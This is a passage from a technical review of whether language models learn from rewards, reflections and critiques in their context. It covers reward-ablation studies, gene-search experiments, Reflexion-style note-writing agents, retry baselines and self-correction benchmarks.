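Low rewards and instructions did little to stop the copying. With only the problem in the context, 16.3% of the model's programs matched one of the ten stored attempts. This rose to 30.5% when the context also included the attempts with their true rewards. It was still about 27% when every reward was 0, and about 30% when the prompt included instructions not to imitate repeated failures and to try something different. So on these problems, following the text explains the model's behaviour no better than learning from reward does. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports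 a similar effect in reasoning tasks, where a wrong attempt in the context can make a model more likely to repeat the same errors, even when the prompt marks the attempt as wrong.

### Scrambled attempts

If the model imitates the attempts, it might copy their content or only their general form. To test this, Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts by putting the middle lines of programs in a random order, mixing lines from two attempts, or inserting a stray token so that the program could no longer run. With ten intact attempts from an earlier run in its context, Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.245 on MBPP. With damaged ones it scored between 0.242 and 0.251. Attempts at other problems lowered the score to 0.122.

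They conclude that the form of an attempt and its relevance to the task matter more than whether it is correct. The claim about form goes further than the evidence. A program with scrambled lines still contains the right function names, most of the right steps and often the idea behind the solution, and a capable reader can put the lines back in order.

It is also unclear how much the intact attempts helped, because this comparison doesn't include a model with an empty context. If they didn't help, scrambling them couldn't remove any benefit. The problem is more serious in ScienceWorld, where scores can be negative because the game gives −100 for some serious mistakes. The average score was −42.2 with intact attempts from an earlier run, −38.6 when their actions were shuffled, and −43.0 with attempts at a different task. Because the scores with intact attempts and attempts at a different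 task were almost the same, this experiment doesn't show that relevance to the task matters much in ScienceWorld. It also can't show that the model uses a shuffled attempt as well as an ordered one.

### Did the tests give rewards a fair chance?

The open models in the study have 4 to 9 billion parameters, within the range where Krishna Kumar found no reversal of labels. Kwon and colleagues say they did not test very large models. They did test three commercial models, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which improved on more problems than most of the open models but were hardly more sensitive to reward by their count.

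In ScienceWorld, the prompt told the model to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid repeating those with low ones. It also required exactly one action with no explanation, and answers were cut off after 32 tokens. The model therefore had no room to compare ten episodes in writing. The Python prompts also asked for only code.

In the last row of the table, writing a short thought about the earlier attempts before answering made Qwen-3.5-9B more selective. It replayed the best attempt in 5.7% of programs and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This may be only because the thought gave the model a chance to check the code. Reasoning alone doesn't ensure sensitivity to rewards, since GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering the Python problems and each still had only two reward-sensitive problems out of 60.

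The format of the reward also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the words did lower performance. A small model may therefore be able to use a reward given in words while ignoring the same information given as a number. This result counts against the broader claim that reward content doesn't matter.

The most important limitation is probably the choice of Python problems. The attempts came from the model itself, so it could already write any good program in the context. The model can also judge a program partly by reading it. If it is 95% sure that a program is correct, a mark of right or wrong gives it only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit if it considers both equally likely. When rewards give a model little new information, removing them should have little effect, even if the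 model is good at learning from reward.

### Searches where the model can't know the answer

Biological screening is a better test in this respect. A laboratory can switch off a gene in human cells and measure the effect, but nobody can predict the effect from the gene's name. The model chooses a batch of genes, is shown which ones had an effect (the hits), and chooses the next batch. The score counts each gene only once, so repeating a successful choice doesn't raise it, and the model has to find other genes like it.

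Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, used existing data to simulate five such searches, each testing five batches of 128 genes chosen from more than 18,000. In one version, they shuffled the results among the tested genes before showing them to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, found an average of 53 hits with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. Smaller open models also did no better with true results.

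This finding is more troubling for in-context reinforcement learning than the one on Python problems, because here the results contained information that the models lacked and that standard statistical methods could use. In one search, a method that used Llama 3.1 8B's own numerical representations of the genes found 148 hits, while the model itself found 39. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models chose genes from prior knowledge and didn't adapt.

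This conclusion no longer holds for newer models, at least in some searches. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) simulated searches through about 8,000 genes for hits, meaning genes that change a particular feature of a cell under the microscope. Each search had ten batches of 100 genes. The table gives the average number of hits over ten features, with ten searches for each.

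| Player | No results shown | Shuffled results | True results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.1 | – | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 29.3 |

Choosing genes at random found 11.0 hits. Without feedback, Sonnet 4.6 found nearly twice as many because of its existing knowledge of biology, and showing it the true results added almost nine more. Shuffling the results removed this entire gain. If the list of tested genes had been enough, as the earlier attempts were for Qwen-3.5-9B, most of the gain should have remained after shuffling.

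The model's reasoning shows how the results helped. After a hit in one gene of a protein complex, which is a group of proteins that work together, it tested the genes for the other proteins in the group. To do this, it needed both its knowledge from training of which proteins belong to the complex and the experimental result showing that this complex mattered.

Wainrib and colleagues' prompt listed the most common opening letters among the names of the successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so the program that made this list had done part of the generalising for the model, just as programs in some bandit experiments calculated the averages. A model could pick genes whose names began with those letters without estimating how likely each gene was to be a hit.

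The failure of Sonnet 4.5 is also hard to interpret, because about 45% of the genes it proposed weren't in the available set and the program replaced many of these with random genes. The older model may have learned something from the results but failed to turn it into valid choices. Wainrib and colleagues argue that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can learn from such feedback, but two versions of one model are weak evidence for a threshold.

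*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) has since run the simpler ablation on gene searches with several families of language models. It kept the list of tested genes but removed the marks showing which ones were hits, and every model found fewer hits. On Python problems, however, the same change left Qwen-3.5-9B's curve almost unaltered.

However, feedback doesn't help in every task of this sort. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 guided a search through protein measurements. Receiving results repeatedly gave no detectable advantage over making one recommendation at the start, and replacing a detailed report with a single score made almost no difference. The confidence interval doesn't rule out a small benefit. New results are useful only if they would change the next choice, and they may change little when the first recommendation is already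 good.

### Following the scores and ignoring the order

*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated rewards from position more cleanly than the other studies. It gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, a record of 24 earlier trials of four methods for choosing data for a small prediction program. Each trial had a score for how well the program then predicted. Astra had to pick one of the four methods for a new task.

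In one version, Xu and colleagues swapped only the scores between methods. This changed about 81% of Astra's choices, after allowing for differences between repeated runs. In another, they moved each method together with its score to a new place in the record, and none of Astra's choices changed. Astra always picked the method with the highest average score, even when the scores were false. Its choice matched the most frequent method only 18% of the time and the latest method only 20%.

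Copying by frequency or position can't produce these choices. They match the choices of a greedy player that has worked out an average for every option, as GPT-5-mini did when asked for the highest average in a list. This evidence comes from a large model at its highest reasoning setting, choosing from a short menu, so it doesn't contradict the results on small models writing programs. Using a different procedure, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B changed 25% of its choices when the scores were swapped and 15% when only the order changed. Three versions of GPT-5.6 changed less than 2% of their choices when the order changed.

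A model can follow scores without improving much from them. In a longer test, Astra saw eight earlier trials of a prediction program, ran three new ones, and then submitted a final version. With true scores, its final result averaged 0.618, hardly better than random search at 0.610. With swapped scores, its average dropped to 0.359, below random search at 0.443. The scores had a large effect on Astra's choices, but most of that effect was visible only when the scores were false.

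Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in debugging. Astra chose among 12 possible repairs for each of 24 faulty programs, after reading the scores of four earlier attempts. Swapping these scores changed its first choice in about 60% of cases. Astra could run further tests and often recovered, but its final score on hidden tests still fell from 1.000 to 0.875. So rewards can matter in programming too, at least when the model chooses between given repairs instead of writing the whole program.

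### When do altered rewards matter?

The results may conflict because only in some experiments did the reward give the model information it couldn't work out from the attempt. A reader can often see what is wrong with a short program, for example, but can't tell whether an unfamiliar gene is a hit.

| Study and model | Could the model judge an attempt without its reward? | Effect of false or missing rewards |
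|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B, Python problems | Partly, by reading the program | Average scores hardly changed |
| Gupta and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gene search | Only by a guess from prior knowledge | No loss of hits |
| Wainrib and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gene search | Only by a guess from prior knowledge | The whole gain disappeared |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, menu of four methods | Hardly | Most choices changed |

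The second row shows that supplying missing information isn't enough for a reward to help, since the model must also be able to use it. The classification experiments with meaningless labels show the same thing. A Llama model rose from 3.0% to 58.4% on Banking77 when Monea and colleagues used a program to keep only its successes, but stayed near 2% when its failures remained in the record. The rewards contained everything the model needed to learn the labels, but it couldn't use them without the program's filtering.

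The results on ScienceWorld still conflict. Song and colleagues found that rewards of zero lowered performance, while Kwon and colleagues found that false or missing rewards made little difference. What the reward reveals can't explain this, because both studies used the same game. The conflict could come from the models, since Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and Kwon and colleagues used Qwen-3.5-9B. It could also come from the prompts, which differed, or from the scoring, since Song and colleagues counted the best result so far and Kwon and colleagues counted the current attempt.

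A decisive experiment would have to change one of these things at a time, on a task where copying can't succeed. Suppose a player searches for valuable minerals that belong to six invented families. The experimenter draws a new value for each family in every game, so the player can't have learned the values in training. The record shows several minerals from each family with their rewards, and the player must choose among minerals that aren't in the record. The prompt identifies the numbers as rewards but doesn't explain how to use them.

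The experimenter would swap the rewards between mineral families while keeping the same minerals in the same order. Separately, they would change the order of the minerals and how often each family appears, while keeping every mineral's reward. A model that estimates the value of each family should choose among minerals it has never seen according to the swapped rewards, while a model that copies earlier attempts should favour the most recent or most common family regardless of its rewards.

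A second version of the game would use names that make it obvious which family is valuable, such as gold and gravel. If rewards matter mainly when they give the model new information, swapping the rewards should change many choices in the first version and fewer in the second. Small and large models would need to play both versions, with and without written reasoning, because existing studies mostly changed the task, the model and the amount of reasoning at the same time. Ties would need to be counted separately.

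## How do agents that write notes about their failures improve?

A score can show that an attempt failed but not why. Some agents (language models that a program lets act over many steps) have to work out the reason themselves. After a failure, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the context of the next attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and called it verbal reinforcement learning. It is hard to show that the notes help, because the agent also gets another try and might have succeeded without them.

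### The Reflexion loop

In Reflexion, a language model called the actor attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator can be a language model, a fixed rule, a set of tests or a comparison with the right answer. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the attempt, its score and any earlier notes, then writes a new note, called a reflection. The program stores the note and restarts the task with the stored notes in the actor's context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. The program usually keeps only one to three notes, because the models of the time couldn't read much text at once.

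In one example from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Both were on desk 1, but the agent picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp from there, which did nothing. In its note, the agent blamed the order of the steps and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next try, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug first again, and switched on the lamp. The diagnosis was wrong, but the agent succeeded because its note included the lamp's location.

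### From a failed test to a new program

For programming tasks, GPT-4 first writes up to six tests of its own. The benchmark's hidden tests only determine the final score. In an invented example, the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. GPT-4's first program sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. This works for [1, 2, 3], but the program fails GPT-4's test for [5, 5, 3] because it returns 5 instead of 3.

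GPT-4 then reads the program and the test results and writes a note: "I didn't remove duplicates before sorting, so the second 5 counted as a separate number. I should keep only distinct values and return None if fewer than two remain." For the next try, the context contains the old program, the test results, the note and an instruction to apply the necessary changes. The new program removes the duplicates and passes the tests, so the loop stops.

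In this example, GPT-4 wrote the program, the tests and the note. The only information from outside the model was the result of running the code, which showed that the program had returned 5. In the note, GPT-4 translated this result into a specific change to the program.

### Results and ablations

On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues used GPT-3 and counted a try as failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 tries. Without notes, but with the same rule and the same chance to start again, it stopped improving after six or seven tries and finished about 22 percentage points lower.

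HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When GPT-4 could search Wikipedia, writing notes raised its accuracy on 100 of these questions from 39% to 51%. Agents without notes could also retry, but they never solved a question they had first got wrong. When Shinn and colleagues instead gave the model the relevant articles, showing it a note along with its previous attempt raised accuracy eight points above showing the attempt alone.

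In one printed example, the question had only two possible answers, so the evaluator's verdict revealed the correct one. The model was asked whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands. It answered Doherty and was told this was wrong. It then wrote that both had been in seven bands and concluded that the answer was Craig, which was correct but didn't follow from what it had written.

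Reflexion solved 91.0% of the Python problems in HumanEval, compared with 80.1% for a single program from GPT-4. On the Python problems in MBPP, it solved 77.1%, fewer than the 80.1% GPT-4 solved alone. Reflexion stops and submits a program once it passes tests the model wrote itself, and on MBPP those tests missed too many errors. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

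Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language.

| Version | Own tests | Written reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one program | No | No | 60% |
| Reflection only | No | Yes | 52% |
| Tests only | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was right, and it damaged some good programs by continuing to edit them. With tests but no reflection, it saw the failures but did no better than when it wrote only one program. This supports the claim that the written explanation matters, but the eight-point gain from adding reflection amounts to only four problems. If the two versions were equally good and differed on four problems, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four favoured the same version.

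### Self-Refine

In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model answers, criticises its own answer in words, and rewrites it with the critique in its context, without a separate evaluator. It can then repeat the last two steps. The critique answers a question suited to the task, such as how to make a text more positive. Unlike Reflexion, Self-Refine works on one piece of text and keeps no memory of lessons from failed attempts.

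*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and sorts them by when language takes effect. Language can define the task before the agent starts, guide the agent while its weights stay fixed, or help train the weights. Reflexion and Self-Refine both belong to the second group. The survey gives reflection too much credit when it attributes Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval to "verbal self-reflection alone", because the agent also had tests and several tries. On the Rust problems, reflection without tests made the agent perform worse.

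Self-Refine is even weaker evidence of learning from experience, because its critique, like a self-assigned score, adds no outside information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes the result as closer to writing a fresh answer than to revising one, which is a reason to compare any such method with plain retrying.

### Four sources of gain

An agent that writes notes can outperform a model that answers only once for four reasons, of which only the last is specific to the notes. The agent gets more tries, it can stop at the first success, the feedback may contain new information, and the notes may help the model use the information it has.

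Suppose a model learns nothing and solves a task with probability 0.3 on every independent try. If it can make four tries and stops when one succeeds, it solves the task with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task on every try does no better on its fourth try than on its first. But the chance that it has solved the task at least once rises from 30% after one try to 51%, 66% and 76% after two, three and four tries, which looks like a learning curve.

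The extra tries help only if something can identify a right answer. If the program always submitted the fourth answer, the success rate would stay at 30%. Tests that accept every right answer but also one in five wrong answers give a success rate between that and the rate with perfect tests. Each try then ends the loop with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and 68% of the accepted answers are right, so over four tries the model submits a right answer about 61% of the time.

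As in the Game of 24, tasks vary too much in difficulty for a calculation based on the average first-try success rate to replace an actual retry baseline. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 HotPotQA questions without notes, and it got 36% right on the first try. If every try at every question had an independent 36% chance of success, five tries would solve 89% of the questions, but plain retrying solved only 50%.

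### Comparisons with plain retrying

Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retries on ALFWorld and HotPotQA, but on HumanEval they compared its several tries with a single program. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison by running GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the sample tests that came with the problem. One version, called warming, also raised the temperature slightly with each try. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best agent design they tested, and Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming. They concluded that it was still unclear whether reflection helps with writing code, and suggested that it might help on harder problems. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) also questions whether reflection justifies its cost on reasoning problems.

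Bai and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. Every method started from the same first attempt and had the same number of tries, and the plain retry agent received no text about earlier failures. They tested three 2026 models on MiniWoB, a set of small web browser tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflexion did better than plain retrying in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in two. On WebShop, it raised GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55%, with a confidence interval for the gain of 8 to 25 points, but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 46%. Notes therefore now help some models on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped their 2023 test after four tries without improvement.

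| Comparison | What the agent without notes could do | Effect of adding notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues, ALFWorld | Retry | +22 points |
| Shinn and colleagues, HumanEval | Write one program | +11 points |
| Shinn and colleagues, hard Rust problems | Retry and see test results | +8 points |
| Kapoor and colleagues, HumanEval | Retry against sample tests | No significant gain |
| Bai and colleagues, ALFWorld | Retry | +1.5 points |
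| Bai and colleagues, HotPotQA | Retry | −1 point |
| Bai and colleagues, MiniWoB and WebShop | Retry | −4 to +16 points |

Bai and colleagues reproduced almost none of the original gain on ALFWorld and HotPotQA. Their agent used a different model and had fewer tries than the original agent, which may explain some of the difference. Retrying without notes did help on HotPotQA, where the agent solved 14 questions that it had first got wrong.

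Notes have a small average effect on ALFWorld because they help on some tasks and hurt on nearly as many others. The agent solved 15 tasks with notes that it missed when retrying without them, and missed 13 that it solved without them. A note helps when it identifies the right problem, but a wrong note can keep the agent repeating a failed approach. When the program hid the notes on a random quarter of the later tries, the agent solved 81.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. A greedy player in a bandit task would similarly benefit from some exploration.

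Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, found a similar pattern in visual puzzles, where their agent gained more from searching for a new rule after a failure than from revising its program. The agent looks for the rule behind a few example grids, writes a program for it, and revises the program when it fails on the examples. Removing these revisions lowered accuracy by only 0.75 points. Allowing the agent to search for a new rule after a failure raised accuracy from 57.5% to 67.25%, but more than doubled the cost.

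Even a fair retry baseline cannot show whether an agent improves because of its reflection or because of the information in the feedback, since the retrying agent has neither. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) used a more precise design for multiple-choice questions. One agent learned only that its answer was wrong and tried again, while others also received written reflections. The answer choices were removed from most of these reflections because an agent could otherwise copy the right answer.

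### Why a note works as an instruction

The reflection "keep only distinct values" would help even a model that had never seen the failed program or its score. The model only has to follow it and doesn't need to expect a reward for doing so.

The Reflexion loop also gives a model little evidence for forming a reward expectancy, because it stops at the first success and so every note follows a failure. A record of failures could lower the value the agent assigns to approaches it has tried, but it can't show that any of them works. The reward mainly determines whether the loop continues, while changes in the agent's approach come from the text of the note.

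Later work separates the note from the reward even more clearly. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts a task, reads the feedback and writes a reflection. It then tries again, seeing the task and the reflection but not the first attempt or its reward. The second attempts earned more reward on average than the first. An extra try alone wouldn't raise the average, so the reflections probably helped, although the model was also in training and may have been learning to follow them.

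If notes work as instructions, the part that says what to do should matter most. Nemkova (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, tested this on forecasts of armed conflict. Structured questions to help the model diagnose its uncertainty did no better than ordinary reflection (accuracy scores of 0.296 and 0.297). Giving GPT-4o a vocabulary for types of uncertainty didn't help significantly either, but telling it which action to take did (p = 0.025). This fits the instruction explanation, but it is one fairly weak result from a specialised task.

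Notes also don't seem to work by making the model copy its failures. In Kwon and colleagues' programming experiment, writing a short thought first made Qwen-3.5-9B less likely to reproduce its worst program.

A reward expectancy could still play a part in writing the note, because the model has to decide which change is worth trying. In VEX², a method from Bai and colleagues, the model makes this decision explicit by listing possible approaches after each failure and dividing the remaining tries among them. In one example, an agent had failed to buy the right make-up foundation and had five tries left. It assigned three to a different product, two to checking the first product's options again, and none to repeating the purchase. It bought a different product on the next try and succeeded.

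VEX² beat plain retrying in all six combinations of model and task, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in four of them. The allocation resembles a reward expectancy because it ranks the options by how promising they seem and the model revises it after each failure. However, the prompt asks for this ranking, and the model may base it on general knowledge about shopping instead of past rewards.

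### Keeping the values outside the model

In other agents, a program keeps the values itself. EARN, which Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, does this for a frozen model, Gemma 4. At each step of a game, Gemma proposes several actions and says how confident it is in each. The program turns these figures into probabilities p₀. It then looks up how useful each action was in similar situations and changes the probabilities so that

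p(a) is proportional to p₀(a) × e^(βA).

A is the action's credit relative to the other proposals, and β sets how strongly credits change the probabilities. Suppose Gemma gives "go north" a probability of 0.7 and "open door" 0.3. If their relative credits are −1 and +1 and β = 1, the probabilities become 0.24 and 0.76, so the agent now usually opens the door instead of going north.

When the game's score rises, the program credits the actions that led up to the increase, giving the most credit to the last one. It gives less credit if the agent has already reached that score several times. This is a little like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, in which a fully expected reward produces no learning. But EARN compares the score with an earlier level of progress instead of calculating a prediction error for each action.

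In the last four episodes, the program also repeats the actions of a successful earlier route, as long as the situation still matches. In the Jericho text adventures, this replaced 79% to 86% of the calls in which Gemma would have proposed actions. EARN had the best or joint-best average over these episodes in 14 of 15 settings. Much of this result, but not all of it, comes from repeating recorded routes. In the game ZTUU, EARN's score fell from 20.8 to 12.0 without this step, still above the 3.8 scored by an agent that only had transcripts of earlier games in its context.

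EARN's improvement therefore depends on reward, but this isn't evidence that Gemma has a reward expectancy, because the program calculates the credits, stores them and applies them to Gemma's proposals. Gemma also reads some of the stored experience in its prompt, so it may do some of the learning itself, but the scores don't show how much.

Sun and colleagues also ran Reflexion on the same games. It did worse than the agent with plain transcripts in 14 of the 15 settings and matched it in the other. Shinn and colleagues found the opposite on HotPotQA, where adding a reflection to the previous attempt helped. A note about a failure can leave out the commands that worked, which the agent needs again in a long game. The comparison may also be unfair to Reflexion, since Sun and colleagues were testing it against their own method.

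### Learning in context or in weights

Notes and transcripts may be most useful for the information they contain about the environment. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. The program then stored a selected attempt for use on later tasks. The agent had no earlier experience with the task being scored, so repeated tries at that task couldn't inflate the result.

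The agent's average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4% when its context included past attempts. Changing the weights with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes attempts with above-average reward more likely, raised the rate from 28.8% to 37.0%. Using both raised it to 51.6%. So a frozen model can improve more from past attempts in its context than from GRPO training, at least over a few dozen related tasks.

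Mirtaheri and colleagues stored whole attempts rather than reflections, and their agent improved without written lessons. It looked up fewer files in the code repository and soon almost stopped consulting the documentation for the apps it was using, which suggests it had learned from earlier attempts where things were and how to use them. An agent can learn this from any informative transcript, even one that includes no reward.

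The program still used the rewards to choose which attempts to store. One version kept only successes, while another kept the best attempt from each group of 16, even if it had failed. Keeping only successes worked better, by two to six points on average. Mirtaheri and colleagues didn't test false or missing rewards, so their study can't show whether the model itself used the scores in its context.

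Learning from context also had a disadvantage. On the database tasks, the agent increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. It seems to have applied a shortcut that was safe for familiar facts to answers that still needed checking. Adding GRPO largely restored the queries. Copying the short, successful attempts in its context would lead an agent to skip the check, whereas an agent with a good estimate of its chances might have noticed the risk.

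Training can also build the gains from reflection into a model's weights. When a model's second attempt succeeds, Shi and colleagues train the model to produce the same attempt from the task alone. This raised the score of a small Qwen3 model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, to 0.87, compared with 0.06 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained model no longer needs the note, but its improvement now comes from changed weights rather than from learning within one context.

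## How much of the feedback do models take up?

Scores, critiques and notes about a failure help only if the model acts on them. Several studies have measured how well models use feedback of known quality, ranging from no outside information to an exact list of what is wrong. Poor uptake would be evidence against the idea that models learn efficiently from reward, but it wouldn't rule out a weak reward expectancy, because a model with one could still ignore much of its feedback. Good uptake is ambiguous too, because a model that only follows instructions should also do well with a detailed critique.

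### Asking a model to check itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, check the answer for problems, and answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews | Two reviews, stopping at a right answer |
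|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

For the last column, a program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. Some earlier studies that reported large gains used the same rule. This rule can't lower accuracy, because the model never gets to change a correct answer.

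The rule also lets random guessing raise the score. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that was wrong at first and then tried two of the other four at random would find the right one half the time. Guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached. GPT-4 would reach 91% by guessing, but it reached only 85.5%, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

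When GPT-3.5 reviewed its maths answers without being given the true ones, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge their own reasoning. They also suspected that asking for a review pushed models towards a different answer. If so, part of the decline in accuracy came from models following the wording of the request. The decline was sometimes small. Across three wordings of the request, GPT-4-Turbo's maths accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, or one to seven questions out of 200.

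Huang and colleagues traced one earlier gain from revision to the instructions in the prompts. The task was to write a text containing a given list of words. With the prompts from Self-Refine, repeated revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the request for feedback had explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they improved the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered this to 75.1.

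*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same two faults in much of the literature: access to the true answers and weak first prompts. It found no major study in which models improved their best first answers on general tasks using only their own feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues also count the Game of 24 as easy to check, which may be why GPT-4.1's own scores were useful in Song and colleagues' experiment.

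Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after training on many examples of corrections, often more than 100,000. Kamoi and colleagues therefore thought that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, and that models could use it once they had it. Later studies have made the second claim less certain.

### Models trained to correct mistakes

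Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which learn to notice and fix their own errors as they work. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) measured what this training changes by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. In the simplest example, the model explained that the sum is 2 when the user wrote that 1 + 1 = 3, but when the same error was in its own answer, it let the error stand and stopped writing.

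Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot score is 0 if it corrects its own errors as often as the same errors from another source, and 1 if it never corrects its own. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 0.645. On maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.971, but a version of it trained on reasoning that contained corrections scored only 0.134. Reasoning models generally had low scores, and some were negative, which means the model corrected its own errors more often.

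Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the missing corrections. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off rose from 4.5% to 79.3% correct, close to the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. "Wait" doesn't identify the error or explain how to fix it, but in written reasoning a correction often follows it. Tsui found many words like it in data from reasoning models and hardly any in ordinary instruction-training data. So whether a model corrects itself depends partly on the kind of text it is continuing, which fits imitation better than learning from reward.

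These figures overstate how much the blind spot matters in practice. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Every answer in the test contained a planted error, so the figures also can't show how many right answers models would change to wrong ones after "Wait". Nor do the results show whether a current reasoning model would still make such changes in Huang and colleagues' test, where most first answers were correct.

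### Critiques written from the right answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use feedback that is as good as possible without giving the answer away. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the true answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full solution. A program blanked out the final answer if the critique contained it. The model then tried again with every previous attempt and critique in its context, for up to ten rounds.

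The five models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Each model's target was the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback, which allows for problems where the critique was faulty. On AIME, even the best of them remained 15 to 25 percentage points below their target. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

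Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the failures that remained after ten rounds of feedback. It classified 63% to 100% of them as resistance to clear and correct feedback, depending on the task and the version of Claude. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

In some of these failures, a model may accept a correction but be unable to carry it out, so "resistance" may be the wrong word. In one task, the models multiplied five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which uses 16 digits instead of ten. None scored above 20%, even with ten rounds of feedback. They may have tried to follow the critique but made new mistakes.

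Lack of ability does not easily explain repeated failures on multiple-choice questions. Each question in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, has four options, so a model that eliminates every option marked wrong must be right by the fourth try. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept choosing the same one or two options over many rounds, even though the feedback had already ruled them out.

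This is strong evidence against efficient learning from reward, but it doesn't rule out a weak expectancy. Suppose a model values option A at 0.9 and option B at 0.05 before any feedback, and updates by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.1. After A is marked wrong ten times, its value has fallen only to 0.31, so the model still chooses A. Copying would also produce the repetition, because each wrong attempt adds another copy of the same answer to the context.

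If strong initial beliefs kept the models from using feedback, the models should have used it least when they were most confident. Jiang and colleagues tested this on ordinary five-digit multiplication and found no significant relation between a model's initial confidence and its final accuracy. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because they measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, and a model may assign high probability to most tokens in a calculation without being confident in the result.

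Models were no more resistant to feedback about famous people and places than about obscure ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps a problem required also made little difference to their resistance. Different models got stuck on largely different questions, so the resistance wasn't confined to a set of especially hard or faulty questions.

Raising the temperature each round made the answers more varied but produced hardly any more correct ones. Results improved more when the model wrote 25 answers each round and a program discarded any that matched an earlier wrong answer, but the models still fell short of their targets. The program was using the reward on the model's behalf, as the filtering did in the classification experiments, and the gain shows that the model had been making too little use of it.

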